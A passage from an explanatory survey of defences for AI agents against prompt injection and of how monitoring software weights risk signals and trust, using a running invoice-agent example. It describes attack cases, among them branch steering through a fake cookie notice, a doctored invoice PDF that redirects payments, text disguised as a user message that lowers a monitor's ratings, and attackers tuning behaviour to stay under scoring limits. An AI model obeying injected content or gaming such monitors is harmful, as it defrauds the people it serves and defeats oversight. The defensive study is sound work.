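Planning in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to this work by having the planner write out what to do in each situation it could foresee. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. The system kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

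The researchers also found attacks that a fixed plan does not stop. In one, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, the perception model mistakes the advertisement for one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website while following its plan exactly. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL and FIDES can use policies to restrict how untrusted data affects a tool's arguments, but the researchers left those policies out because the effect of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen.

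### Successors that plan around the restrictions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests overstated how much taint tracking limits what an agent can do. Those tests compared a protected agent that received no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an unprotected agent's important actions. A fairer test would compare how much each agent can do without asking for approval.

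PRUDENTIA adds three features to FIDES. It tells the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. It requires the planner to justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make next. It also lets the planner ask a person to endorse a document, which makes the document trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

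| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with taint tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals and a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES.

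PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were easy for this design because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, so it never needed to read the untrusted text.

These results assume that people approve harmless actions and refuse harmful ones. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking. Endorsement reduces the number of requests but makes each mistake more serious. If a clerk wrongly approves a payment, only that payment is lost, but endorsing the altered PDF makes its contents trusted for every later step in the run.

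*SPA* (2026) is for agents that keep information between requests. It labels decisions as well as data, and it checks the labels in a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. If the plan is to pay every invoice on a list that a supplier sent, the supplier has determined how many payments the agent will make, so SPA counts each step in the payment loop as influenced by untrusted content. It also gives the quarantined model's output the same label as its input, so an attacker cannot make text trusted by having the model rewrite it.

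### Label creep

When a label spreads from an item to everything derived from it, almost every item can soon have that label. Once they all do, the label no longer helps to decide anything. Researchers call this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term label explosion.

An agent with memory can quickly lose its trusted status. Suppose the invoice agent saves a summary after each run and reads it at the start of the next. The summary stays trusted only if no run so far has read a PDF. Since 2% of runs involve no PDF, the chance that the summary is still trusted after two runs is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, if the runs are independent. Nearly every later run would start as untrusted, even if staff had written its whole task.

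In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread in groups of agents. In the main tests, five agents shared 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled material kept the label. The simulation tracked sensitive data, but a label for untrusted content spreads by the same rule. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

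With four sensitive calls in each task, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the affected share by about 5 percentage points compared with sending them directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from every agent. Arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points. Connecting every agent to every other avoided this extra spread, and dividing the work among more agents also helped. But the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five fully connected agents to 190 with 20.

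Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. For the invoice agent, this would mean having one agent read PDFs and another make payments. But the label still spread widely when every message took the most direct route. Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need ways to remove labels. Their simulation involved no language models or real work, so it shows how labels spread but not how much useful work a company would lose.

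A company can limit label creep in several ways:

- **Finer labels** cover part of a document or message. An email's date can stay trusted while its body does not.
- **Endorsement** makes selected content trusted for a purpose. A person can grant it, as in PRUDENTIA, or software can first reduce the content to a few fixed options. *Kaer* (2026) uses fixed options so that a planner can learn why another agent's step failed without reading a message from that agent.
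- **Influence analysis** looks for the inputs that shaped an answer. In a method that Costa and colleagues describe, software finds those inputs, generates the answer again from them alone, and gives it only their labels.
- **Soft labels** record how much information an output contains about each source instead of a simple yes or no.

Each method can also remove a label that the operator needed. For example, untrusted text could persuade the agent to endorse it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their conversations, therefore keeps an endorsed item untrusted if untrusted content led to the endorsement.

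### Scoring text for instructions

An injection classifier checks incoming text for signs of an attack. In a common design, software splits a document into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. A model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text turns these numbers into a score, typically from 0 to 1. If a passage scores above a threshold set by the operator, the software can remove the passage, alert a person or lower the run's trust level.

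Some detectors examine the internal activity of the agent's model. TaskTracker, for example, compares this activity before and after the model reads outside text to see whether the model has drifted to a different task.

As with the automated judges of agent runs, a classifier's detection rate depends on which attacks the test includes. Suppose a classifier catches every crude command to ignore earlier instructions, but only a quarter of the attacks that look like business correspondence. On a test with 80 crude attacks and 20 businesslike ones, it would detect 85%. With 20 crude attacks and 80 businesslike ones, it would detect 40%.

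The main studies of taint tracking, by Costa and colleagues and by Kolluri and colleagues, did not compare their systems with a classifier. The closest figure is for Tool Filter, which Costa and colleagues call the best reported probabilistic defence, meaning one that makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. Before work begins, Tool Filter has a language model remove the tools that a task does not need. This reduced the number of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 152 to 20, or by 87%. That is not a detection rate, because Tool Filter does not read the incoming text. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can make it much less effective than such tests suggest.

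Classifiers have a more basic difficulty with the altered invoice, because honest suppliers also write "please note that our bank details have changed". A fraudulent notice might differ from a genuine one only in the account number, and in that case no analysis of the wording can separate the two. Classifiers are more useful for detecting text that has no place in an invoice, such as a request to hide something from the user.

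A low score is therefore a poor reason to trust a document. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier has checked it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee too much. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under restricted permissions, uses classifiers only to block an action or refer it to a person, never to allow it. If the classifier misses an attack, the other restrictions still apply.

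### Testing whether content changed the action

The direct way to test for influence is to run the agent again without the content and see whether it does the same thing. For the invoice agent, the operator would have to remove only the notice about the bank, because removing the whole PDF would also remove the amount to pay. One repetition is weak evidence, since a model can respond differently to identical input. If the agent changed the bank details in nine of ten runs with the notice and none of ten without it, the operator could be confident that the notice was responsible. But those 20 runs would have to take place in a test environment, and the payment would have to wait.

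MELON, a defence from 2025, reverses the test by keeping the outside content, masking the user's request and running the agent again. If the agent proposes the same action without the request, the outside content probably prompted it. For the altered invoice, MELON would mask the request to pay and check whether the agent still tried to change the bank details.

This test can miss harm that is built into the user's task. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used a third-party script to prepare a presentation, and the script secretly added a note to the slides. MELON compared the action with the masked run, found a similarity of 0.000 against a threshold of 0.65, and allowed the script to run. Running the script was part of the job, so there was no sign that outside content had redirected the agent.

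Even with a perfect test of whether external content influenced the agent, the operator would still have to decide whether that influence was legitimate, because the genuine bank notice and the fraudulent one both cause the agent to change the details.

### Who authorised the action

Qin and colleagues therefore ask whether a trusted person or policy authorised the action. They call the failure to distinguish information from permission "authority confusion", and summarise their rule as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." An agent may read in a PDF that a supplier has changed banks, but it still needs permission from a trusted person or policy to update the record.

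The AIRGuard system intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It records the kind of action the agent proposes, the action's target, the change it would make, and the document or other resource that most directly prompted it. It then looks for a grant of authority that covers the action. Each grant specifies who issued it, which agent it applies to, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. AIRGuard rejects any grant issued by a web page, a tool result or another untrusted resource.

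| | Change prompted only by the PDF | Change requested by accounts staff |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Change supplier's bank details | Change supplier's bank details |
| Prompted by | PDF | Staff request |
| Authority | Permission to pay invoice 4471 | Permission to update this supplier's details |
| Covers the action? | No | Yes |
| Likely response | Ask a person, or block | Allow and record |

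AIRGuard also labels resources by origin and assigns them a level of trust. These labels affect how closely it inspects an action, but they do not decide the outcome. It estimates the risk of sensitive actions, and a high estimate can lead to a stricter response. It does not authorise an action that no grant covers, however low the estimated risk. AIRGuard also keeps a record of earlier steps, so it can respond to combinations such as reading a password and then sending data to an outside address.

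Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish a record of who delegated authority to whom from a record of where information came from. A payment system appears in both because it carries out instructions and also returns text that might contain instructions. They propose checking both records at each tool call.

Qin and colleagues compared AIRGuard with MELON and ARGUS on two benchmarks. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each decision. The AgentTrap benchmark has 91 attacks through add-on skills and scripts, and DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks in areas such as finance and law. Each benchmark also has 50 ordinary tasks.

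| Defence | DTAP-150 with Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | AgentTrap with Claude Sonnet 4.6: attacks succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 94.0% | 36.3% | 88.0% |
| ARGUS | 4.0% | 52.0% | 5.5% | 88.0% |
| MELON | 5.0% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 92.0% |
| AIRGuard | 6.0% | 76.0% | 5.5% | 84.0% |

On DTAP-150, AIRGuard allowed slightly more attacks than the other defences compared but completed many more ordinary tasks. On AgentTrap with Sonnet, ARGUS matched AIRGuard against attacks and completed two more ordinary tasks. AIRGuard had a clearer advantage on AgentTrap with GPT-5.3-codex, where 9.9% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 25.3% against ARGUS and 26.4% against MELON.

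With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt instead of enforcing it in software reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17%, while the full system reduced them to 4%. A policy in the prompt is more text for the model to interpret, so it has the same weakness as the user's original request.

Checking authority still requires judgement. Six of the nine AgentTrap attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.3-codex did so because AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. AIRGuard must also determine what the user's task permits, which is hard when the task is vague.

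### A weighted signal or a fixed restriction

An operator can count an agent's exposure to external content toward a risk score, along with the hour, volume and order of its actions. Alternatively, the operator can have exposure trigger a fixed restriction whatever the score, such as a ban on payments without approval.

An operator who treats external content as a weighted signal can vary the response with the circumstances. A PDF from an unknown sender is more worrying than one from a supplier the company has used for ten years, though both are external content. The operator can weigh the sender along with a classifier's score and any departure from the agent's usual sequence of actions. Routine work continues, and people examine only the runs that look worst. A fixed rule that interrupts nearly every run may protect less than intended, because staff will learn to approve everything.

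With this approach, reassuring signals can hide a dangerous one. The altered invoice run has normal timing and volume, and exposure to external content is so common in healthy runs that its statistical weight is close to zero. An attacker can also influence some of the other signals, for example by writing in ordinary business language or sending the PDF in the morning.

Advocates of fixed restrictions reply that the operator should not have to guess whether a document is hostile. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This makes the agents less flexible, but it gives the operator a limit that text in a document cannot override. Kolluri and colleagues make the same point about PRUDENTIA, where labels and policy determine when the software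 sends a request to a person, and the model cannot skip that step.

These guarantees hold only if the labels are right and the policy covers the harmful action. FIDES and PRUDENTIA treat the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, so they do not protect against a malicious tool description. They also do not prevent the agent from misunderstanding its task. FIDES completed about half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as an unrestricted agent did.

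Fixed restrictions and scores can work together if scores can add restrictions but never lift them. AIRGuard's risk estimates and the classifiers in *Agent libOS* already follow this rule. An operator can then reserve fixed restrictions for actions that are hard to undo and use scores for the rest, but still has to decide when a restriction ends.

How much the fixed rule disrupts the invoice agent's work depends mostly on how much the rule covers. A ban on all payments after reading external content would interrupt 98% of runs. A narrower rule could let the agent keep paying accounts already on file but require staff to confirm any change to bank details before the agent makes it. The agent makes such changes about once a working day, so the narrower rule would stop the altered run and require about one confirmation a day.

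## How the signals are weighted and combined

On its night run, the invoice agent started at 02:10, read a PDF and made 90 permitted calls to the payment system in an hour. A rule about bank details would not affect this run, and none of these facts is enough to tell whether the agent is compromised. To produce one risk score, the monitoring software needs a weight for the start time, the number of calls and the PDF. Probability theory gives an ideal rule for setting these weights, but most published scoring systems only approximate it.

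### Likelihood ratios

A signal's weight should depend on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is when the agent is compromised than when it is healthy. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 20% of compromised runs and 1% of healthy runs take place at unusual hours. The likelihood ratio of an unusual hour is then 20. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the agent is compromised:

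posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If one run in 1,000 is compromised, the odds before anyone looks at the signals are 1 to 999. An unusual hour raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

Suppose high volume also has a ratio of 20. If the two signals are independent, both among compromised runs and among healthy ones, the software can multiply the ratios. The odds become 400 to 999, a probability of 29%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

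log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio for the hour + log ratio for the volume

Each of these signals is worth 4.3 bits. A system that adds up points can therefore be sound, as long as each signal's points are proportional to the logarithm of its ratio.

A likelihood ratio differs from surprisal, which measures only rarity. A run on 29 February is rare, but it is equally rare among compromised runs, so its ratio is 1 and its weight should be zero.

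Ordinary behaviour is also evidence. In the figures above, 80% of compromised runs and 99% of healthy ones take place at normal hours, so a normal hour has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 and slightly lowers the odds of compromise. Most points systems give a normal hour zero points, which makes little difference here. The error is larger when nearly every attack shows the signal, because its absence is then strong evidence that a run is healthy.

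### One backlog, two signals

Unusual hours and high volume are correlated in healthy runs, because a backlog makes the invoice agent work late and fast. Suppose backlogs cause both signals in 0.8% of healthy runs, which leaves 0.2% with only an unusual hour and 0.2% with only high volume. Suppose also that attackers choose the hour and the volume independently.

| Run | Share of compromised runs | Share of healthy runs | Likelihood ratio |
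|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual hour and high volume | 4% | 0.8% | 5 |
| Unusual hour, normal volume | 16% | 0.2% | 80 |
| Normal hour, high volume | 16% | 0.2% | 80 |
| Neither | 64% | 98.8% | 0.65 |

The software counted the backlog twice by multiplying the separate ratios, which gave 400 for a run with both signals instead of the correct 5. This raised the estimated probability that the agent is compromised from about 0.5% to 29%.

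The order is wrong as well as the size. A run with only one of the signals is more suspicious than a run with both, because a backlog would normally have produced both. No system that gives positive points to each signal can reproduce this order. This order doesn't depend on attackers choosing the hour and volume independently. If half of the attackers who work at night also work fast, the ratio is still higher for one signal (50) than for both (12.5).

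The most accurate way to handle the overlap between signals is to estimate a ratio for every combination, but ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations, most of which will never appear in the log. A cruder method is to group related signals and count only the strongest in each group. That would give the night run a ratio of 20, which is still too high but much closer to the correct value than 400.

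When timing and volume are both unusual, the best response is to look for a common cause. If staff left 300 invoices in the queue for the night, both signals are expected, and we learn little about the agent from either. If the queue is empty, a backlog can't explain them, and the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. Even a real backlog doesn't completely clear the agent, since one of the 300 PDFs may contain an injected instruction.

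There is still a reason to respond more strictly to a run with both signals. Ninety calls can do more damage than 40, so the operator may want to stop the faster run even if it is less likely to be an attack. This difference in potential damage should affect the choice of response but not the estimated probability of an attack.

### The weight of exposure to external content

If an attacker can inject instructions only through external content, every injected run contains some, so the likelihood ratio of exposure depends only on how often healthy runs contain it too. The invoice agent reads a PDF in 98% of healthy runs, which gives a ratio of 1/0.98, or 1.02 (0.03 bits). For an agent that reads external content in only 1% of healthy runs, such as one that normally works from an internal database, the ratio is 100 (6.6 bits). If one in 1,000 of that agent's runs is injected, the presence of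 external content raises the probability that a run is injected from 0.1% to about 9%.

Adding a fixed number of points for external content therefore can't work for both agents. If the number is high enough to flag the database agent when it reads its first PDF in months, it will also trigger constant alarms for the invoice agent.

The same reasoning limits the weight of any signal. A signal can appear in at most 100% of compromised runs, so its ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of healthy runs in which it appears. An operator can calculate this limit from the company's own logs without ever having seen an attack.

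For the invoice agent, the absence of external content is far more informative than its presence. Every injected run contains such content, so a run without any has a likelihood ratio of zero and cannot have been injected that way, however suspicious the rest of it looks. Stored memory counts as external content here, since an earlier run could have saved an attacker's text in it.

A thief with the agent's credential may never open a PDF. Only 2% of the agent's healthy runs lack one, so if all of a thief's runs lack one, a missing PDF has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of theft. Because a missing PDF rules out injection but points to theft, the software should keep separate odds for each instead of a single figure for "compromised".

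Specific facts about external content can carry more weight than its presence alone. If a sender who is new to the company appears in half of injected runs but only 5% of healthy ones, that fact has a likelihood ratio of 10.

The weight a PDF deserves as a risk signal also depends on what the agent does after reading it. The invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details about 20 times in four weeks, each time at the request of accounts staff. With no exceptions in 20 cases, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of healthy changes follow a PDF alone. If nearly all injected changes do, that pattern is at least 7 times as common among injected changes as among healthy ones. The PDF is therefore considerable evidence about the bank-detail change, even though it is almost no evidence about the run as a whole.

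### Points in the Agent Control Protocol

Published systems usually assign points directly. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, describes software that scores each request before the agent can carry it out:

risk score = min(100, capability + resource + context + history + anomaly)

The formula works as follows for a payment during the night run, if the company classes the account as sensitive.

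| Term | Example values | Points for the night run |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reading data 0, making a payment 35 | 35 |
| Resource | Public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 | 15 |
| Context | Outside hours 15, address outside the corporate network 20 | 15 |
| History over 24 hours | Anomalous frequency 15, recent denial 20 | 15 |
| Total | | 80 |

At the standard level of autonomy, the software approves requests that score 39 or less, sends a person those that score 40 to 69, and denies those that score 70 or more, so it would deny this payment.

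The total leaves out the anomaly term, which adds points for rapid or repeated requests and for past denials. Fernandez gives the term's maximum as 30 in one passage and 50 in another. A single burst of activity can add points under both history and anomaly, so it is counted twice even before any overlap with the unusual hour.

An ordinary daytime payment from the same account scores 35 + 15, or 50, so a person would have to approve it. At 16 invoices an hour for 14 hours, that is 224 approvals a day. If the company classed the account as public, ordinary payments would score 35 and go through, but the night payment would score 65 and go to a person instead of being denied. The account's classification therefore matters as much as either behavioural signal.

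The payment in the altered-invoice run also scores 50, the same as an honest one, because it happens at a normal hour and speed and the formula has no term for external content. Fernandez places prompt injection outside the protocol's scope and suggests adding a separate filter for it.

The formula ranks the runs in the wrong order of probability when checked against the backlog example. It gives 80 to a payment with both signals and 65 to a payment with only one.

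The scoring also counts the software's own decisions as evidence. After a denial, the agent's next ordinary payment scores 50 + 20, or 70, and the software denies that too. But the first denial adds no new information about the agent, because it was itself based on the hour and the volume the night before.

The points for payments and sensitive accounts measure possible damage rather than suspicion, since every such action earns them. Adding them to the points for suspicion can be justified, because expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, and its logarithm is therefore the sum of their logarithms. But giving 15 points each to a sensitive resource and an unusual hour then implies that the resource multiplies the damage by as much as the hour multiplies the probability. Fernandez labels the figures as example values, and a company would need records of its losses and incidents to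 check them.

Fernandez prefers fixed rules to a learned model because other institutions must be able to reproduce and audit every decision. This is a good reason not to let a model keep changing while it makes decisions, but a weaker reason to choose the points by judgement. A company can estimate weights from data once, publish them and leave them unchanged, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

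### Maximums, sums and multipliers in KYA

KYA (Know Your Agents) is an open-source system from the company Veldt Labs. It starts with a static score from 0 to 100 for what an agent could do, based on its tools, data and supervision (Quadri 2026, *KYA*). Every agent gets 5 points, plus 4 for each tool that can change data and 30 if it operates without human oversight.

For some factors KYA takes the highest applicable value, and for others it adds the values. An agent that handles both personal data (15 points) and health data (30 points) gets 30. An agent with both permission to run code (20 points) and access to a command line (25 points) gets 45. Quadri argues that health data alone makes an agent high-stakes, whereas a second technical power makes it materially more dangerous.

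Taking the maximum also prevents double counting when two facts overlap. *CARE* (2026), which checks an agent's command-line instructions before they run, takes the highest score among the dangerous patterns that a command matches, so ten rules that detect the same trick count once. It then adds this score to those from other kinds of evidence.

KYA adds up points for an agent's input sources, to a maximum of 25:

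| Input source | Points |
|---|---|
| Fetched web pages | 15 |
| User uploads | 15 |
| Unknown | 10 |
| Declared external API | 8 |

A "breadth premium" adds points for an agent with several sources, though Quadri does not give its size. If the operator classes supplier PDFs as user uploads, the invoice agent gets 15 points whether or not a particular run includes one. This suits an agent that reads strangers' documents every day, because that exposure raises its baseline chance of being injected and so belongs in the prior odds.

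Quadri scores unknown sources above a declared API because a missing declaration is suspicious. But it scores them below web pages, so an operator who fails to declare that an agent reads the web would lower the agent's score from 15 to 10.

After adding up the factors, KYA multiplies the total when certain risks occur together:

static score = min(100, total × min(2, product of multipliers))

An agent that can run code and accepts user input gets a multiplier of 1.5, because an attacker may be able to control what it runs. In one of Quadri's tests, this raised an agent's score from 63 to 94, moving it from "high" to "critical", the level at which the default policy requires explicit approval. Multipliers changed the level of two of the six agents tested, but Quadri built those six examples, so the result doesn't show that multipliers improve decisions.

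A multiplier also scales points unrelated to the dangerous combination. The factor of 1.5 adds 10 points to a total of 20 and 30 to a total of 60, even if the extra 40 points come from other factors. KYA also rejects any multiplier below 1, so a combination can never count for less than its parts. This rule prevents an operator from quietly weakening the score, but if it were applied to runtime signals, it would also prevent the correction that the backlog example needs.

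### Variety against repetition

A second KYA score measures what the agent has tried to do, normally over the past 24 hours. It counts six kinds of event, including refused tool calls, attempts to use tools outside the agent's approved list, and data leaks. If *c* is the number of events of one kind and *w* is the weight of that kind, the score is

min(50, sum of w × log₂(1 + c))

The logarithm keeps a very active agent from reaching the limit through volume alone. One event contributes 1 × *w*, ten contribute 3.46 × *w* and 100 contribute 6.66 × *w*. Some compression is reasonable because repeated events often have a single cause, such as a retry loop that keeps making the same forbidden call. If each event were independent evidence, ten would justify ten times the weight of one.

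Quadri says that the formula rewards variety over repetition. In his example, an agent that makes one out-of-scope call and leaks personal data once counts as more suspicious than an agent that makes ten out-of-scope calls. With equal weights the formula gives the opposite result:

- One event of each kind scores log₂ 2 + log₂ 2 = 2.
- Ten events of one kind score log₂ 11 = 3.46.

With equal weights, three repeated events score the same as one event of each kind. The example works only if a data leak weighs at least 2.46 times as much as an out-of-scope call. Quadri does not publish the weights for this score. KYA's separate running trust score deducts 10 points for a leak and 3 for an out-of-scope call, and with those values the example would hold, by 13 to 10.4. But the result would come from the leak's greater severity rather than from variety, since ten leaks would score 34.6, compared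 with 13 for one event of each kind.

KYA adds the runtime score, which is capped at 50, to the static score. Quadri's harmless read-only test agent has a static score of 34, so its total cannot exceed 84, and the critical level starts at 85. The agent's score would stay below that level however much data it leaked, although KYA's other controls could still block individual actions.

The invoice agent's night run would add nothing to the runtime score, because all 90 calls were permitted and KYA counts only misbehaviour. A separate detector raises alerts about bursts by comparing the rate per minute with that of the preceding hour. KYA also doesn't use the runtime score in the controls that approve or block actions, so past misbehaviour does not block legitimate work later. This avoids a problem in the Agent Control Protocol, where one denial leads to the next.

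### Scores and fixed prohibitions

The distinction between scores and fixed conditions predates AI agents. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), also known as Special Publication 800-207, NIST describes how a system can decide on each access request without trusting a user merely for being on the company network. NIST calls the decision process a trust algorithm and describes two types:

- A **criteria-based** algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition that the organisation has set for that resource.
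- A **score-based** algorithm combines values from several data sources, using weights, and grants access if the resulting confidence is above the resource's threshold. Below the threshold it can deny the request or allow less, such as reading a file but not changing it.

NIST also distinguishes algorithms that judge each request alone from those that use recent history. The Agent Control Protocol is score-based and uses history, though its score measures risk, so a high number counts against the agent. NIST leaves the weights to the organisation or to the vendor's formula.

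When signals are combined into a weighted score, one serious finding may not be enough to reach the threshold. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives an example from a vendor's documentation of a system that combines three probabilities with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and quarantines a message at 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores 0.45 × 0.85, or 0.38, if the other two probabilities are zero, so it is not quarantined. Even certainty about any one of the three dangers would not bring the score to 0.6.

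Zabolotnii proposes mandatory checks, or gates. An action goes ahead only if it passes every gate, so a good result elsewhere cannot offset a failure. A check that the software could not complete counts as a failure. Scores can still be used to select cases for a person to review, but not to authorise an action.

Zabolotnii also proves when the two designs agree. Suppose each detector outputs only yes or no, and each is sometimes the only one that outputs yes. A weighted sum then makes the same decisions as the gates exactly when its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight. If the threshold is higher, the detector with the smallest weight cannot stop an action by itself. With the vendor's weights, the threshold must be 0.25 or lower for the two designs to agree.

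He tested both designs on 174 invented file changes by a coding agent, half of them harmful. Of the 63 changes that the software should have blocked outright, the sum with the vendor's settings let 56 through. The gates, which prevent a finding from being diluted in a sum, let none through. But a sum with weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight matched the gates on every case. A different company's AI model then wrote another 124 cases without seeing the gates. On these, the gates and the tuned sum each let through 35 of the 79 changes labelled as harmful. Some of those labels were disputable, but most of the remaining failures came from dangers that no detector recognised, and gates can't supply a missing finding.

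Not every signal should be a gate. If an unusual hour alone could block the invoice agent, the company could never use it to clear a backlog overnight. A gate suits an action that the agent has no authority to take, such as creating an administrator account. That prohibition doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to be compromised, so signs that it is working normally are no reason to lift it.

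An attacker may also be able to influence the score. Zabolotnii cites a research project in which a language model rated each tool call from 0 to 10 and the software held calls that scored 3 or more. When the project's testers added text disguised as a message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below 3.

*A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system for web applications. The system calculates a weighted sum, but certain combinations of signals set a minimum score, such as a sensitive operation on a record that the user has no history of accessing. In a test with 2,000 scripted requests, removing these minimums lowered F1 from 99.9% to 73.9%. The team wrote both the rules and the test, so the size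 of the drop is weak evidence of how much the minimums would matter in real traffic.

Fixed rules can also remove permissions before an agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a layer that removes a permission when the agent holds a dangerous combination, even if earlier layers allowed it. Its main example is what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The rules come from company policy and do not depend on the task's text, so an attacker cannot get around them by manipulating that text. Departments whose approved work needs the combination are exempt, so their agents need some other protection.

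*RATION* (2026) makes a similar division during a run. The software blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint. If a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions. With a threshold of 70 calls an hour, the invoice agent's night run would trigger one hold. The threshold would then rise to 105, and the agent could finish its 90 calls. This works well for an uncompromised agent with a backlog, but an agent that has accepted an injected instruction may confirm the action each time, and after three holds its limit would be about 236 calls an hour.

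### Where the weights come from

A risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often runs are actually compromised. For example, about 30% of the runs rated 30% likely to be compromised turn out to be compromised. A score of 80 in the Agent Control Protocol or KYA does not mean that 80% of such runs are compromised, and neither system's designer presents it as a probability. *CARE* likewise describes its total as a heuristic, "not a learned probability".

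| System | What it scores | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Protocol | Agents' requests | Example values in a policy that the operator can change |
| KYA | Agents and their misbehaviour | Governance literature, Veldt Labs' own attack tests and expert judgement |
| RGE | Departures from the user's task | The researchers' judgement, fixed before testing |
| *CARE* | Command-line instructions | Tuned on a development set, then fixed |

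Only the last of these fitted its weights to data, and its development set contained commands rather than whole runs with timing and volume. Quadri does not claim that KYA's defaults are optimal, and calls calibration from real use the most consequential work remaining. Because KYA publishes every static factor, others can at least check its arithmetic. In one worked example, contributions of 6, 12, 20 and 30 points are added and multiplied by 1.25, which gives 85. The example reports the agent's score as 77 and lists nothing that explains the difference.

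Older systems for monitoring human employees also moved from judgement to data. Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven IRM*, describe a product from their company, Vectoredge, that began with a points system called PRISM. Activity outside business hours earned 5 points, an unknown network address earned 5, and each file moved earned 4. A junior employee who moved five files at night from an unknown address on an unapproved device scored 35. A multiplier of 1.1 for low privileges raised this to 38.5, above the usual alert level of 30.

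For senior administrators the multiplier is between 0.5 and 0.9, so the same activity could score as little as 17.5 and raise no alert. Administrators may well have more legitimate reasons to work at night, but PRISM would also discount the evidence against a thief using an administrator's account, who can do more damage.

Koli and colleagues then trained a neural network on PRISM's output and on activity logs that security experts had labelled. They report 59% fewer false positives. However, the experts' labels and PRISM's points are both judgements, so the network partly learned to reproduce opinions about risk. Fitting weights to outcomes would require records of which accounts were compromised.

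Records of confirmed compromises are scarce for AI agents. Suppose a company has ten, two of them at unusual hours. It would estimate that 20% of compromised runs happen at such hours, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. If 1% of healthy runs happen at those hours, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 56. The company can estimate the 1% much more accurately because it has thousands of healthy runs. It can therefore discard signals that are too common in healthy runs to be useful long before it can tell how much weight to give the rest.

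Staged attacks can supply more examples, but the estimates then reflect the testers' habits. For example, if the testers work office hours, activity at an unusual hour will look like a sign that the agent is safe.

Real attackers can also change their habits once they know the weights. Fernandez found that an adversary who knew his formula could keep every request below the limits. If attackers learned to avoid the night, so that only 2% of compromised runs took place at unusual hours instead of 20%, the signal's likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2. Healthy runs would not change, so the company could not tell from its ordinary logs that the weight was out of date.

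## How trust falls and recovers over time

The morning after its night run, the invoice agent starts at 06:00, reads a PDF and pays an invoice at its usual speed. This run's risk score is ordinary, but the agent's trust score is still low from the night before, so its first payment of the day may need approval. How long the trust score stays low depends on the update rule, which recalculates the score after each new observation.

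### A Beta score with a forgetting factor

Online marketplaces needed update rules before AI agents did. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one that counts a trader's good outcomes (*r*) and bad outcomes (*s*):

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula is the average of a beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe an unknown success rate.

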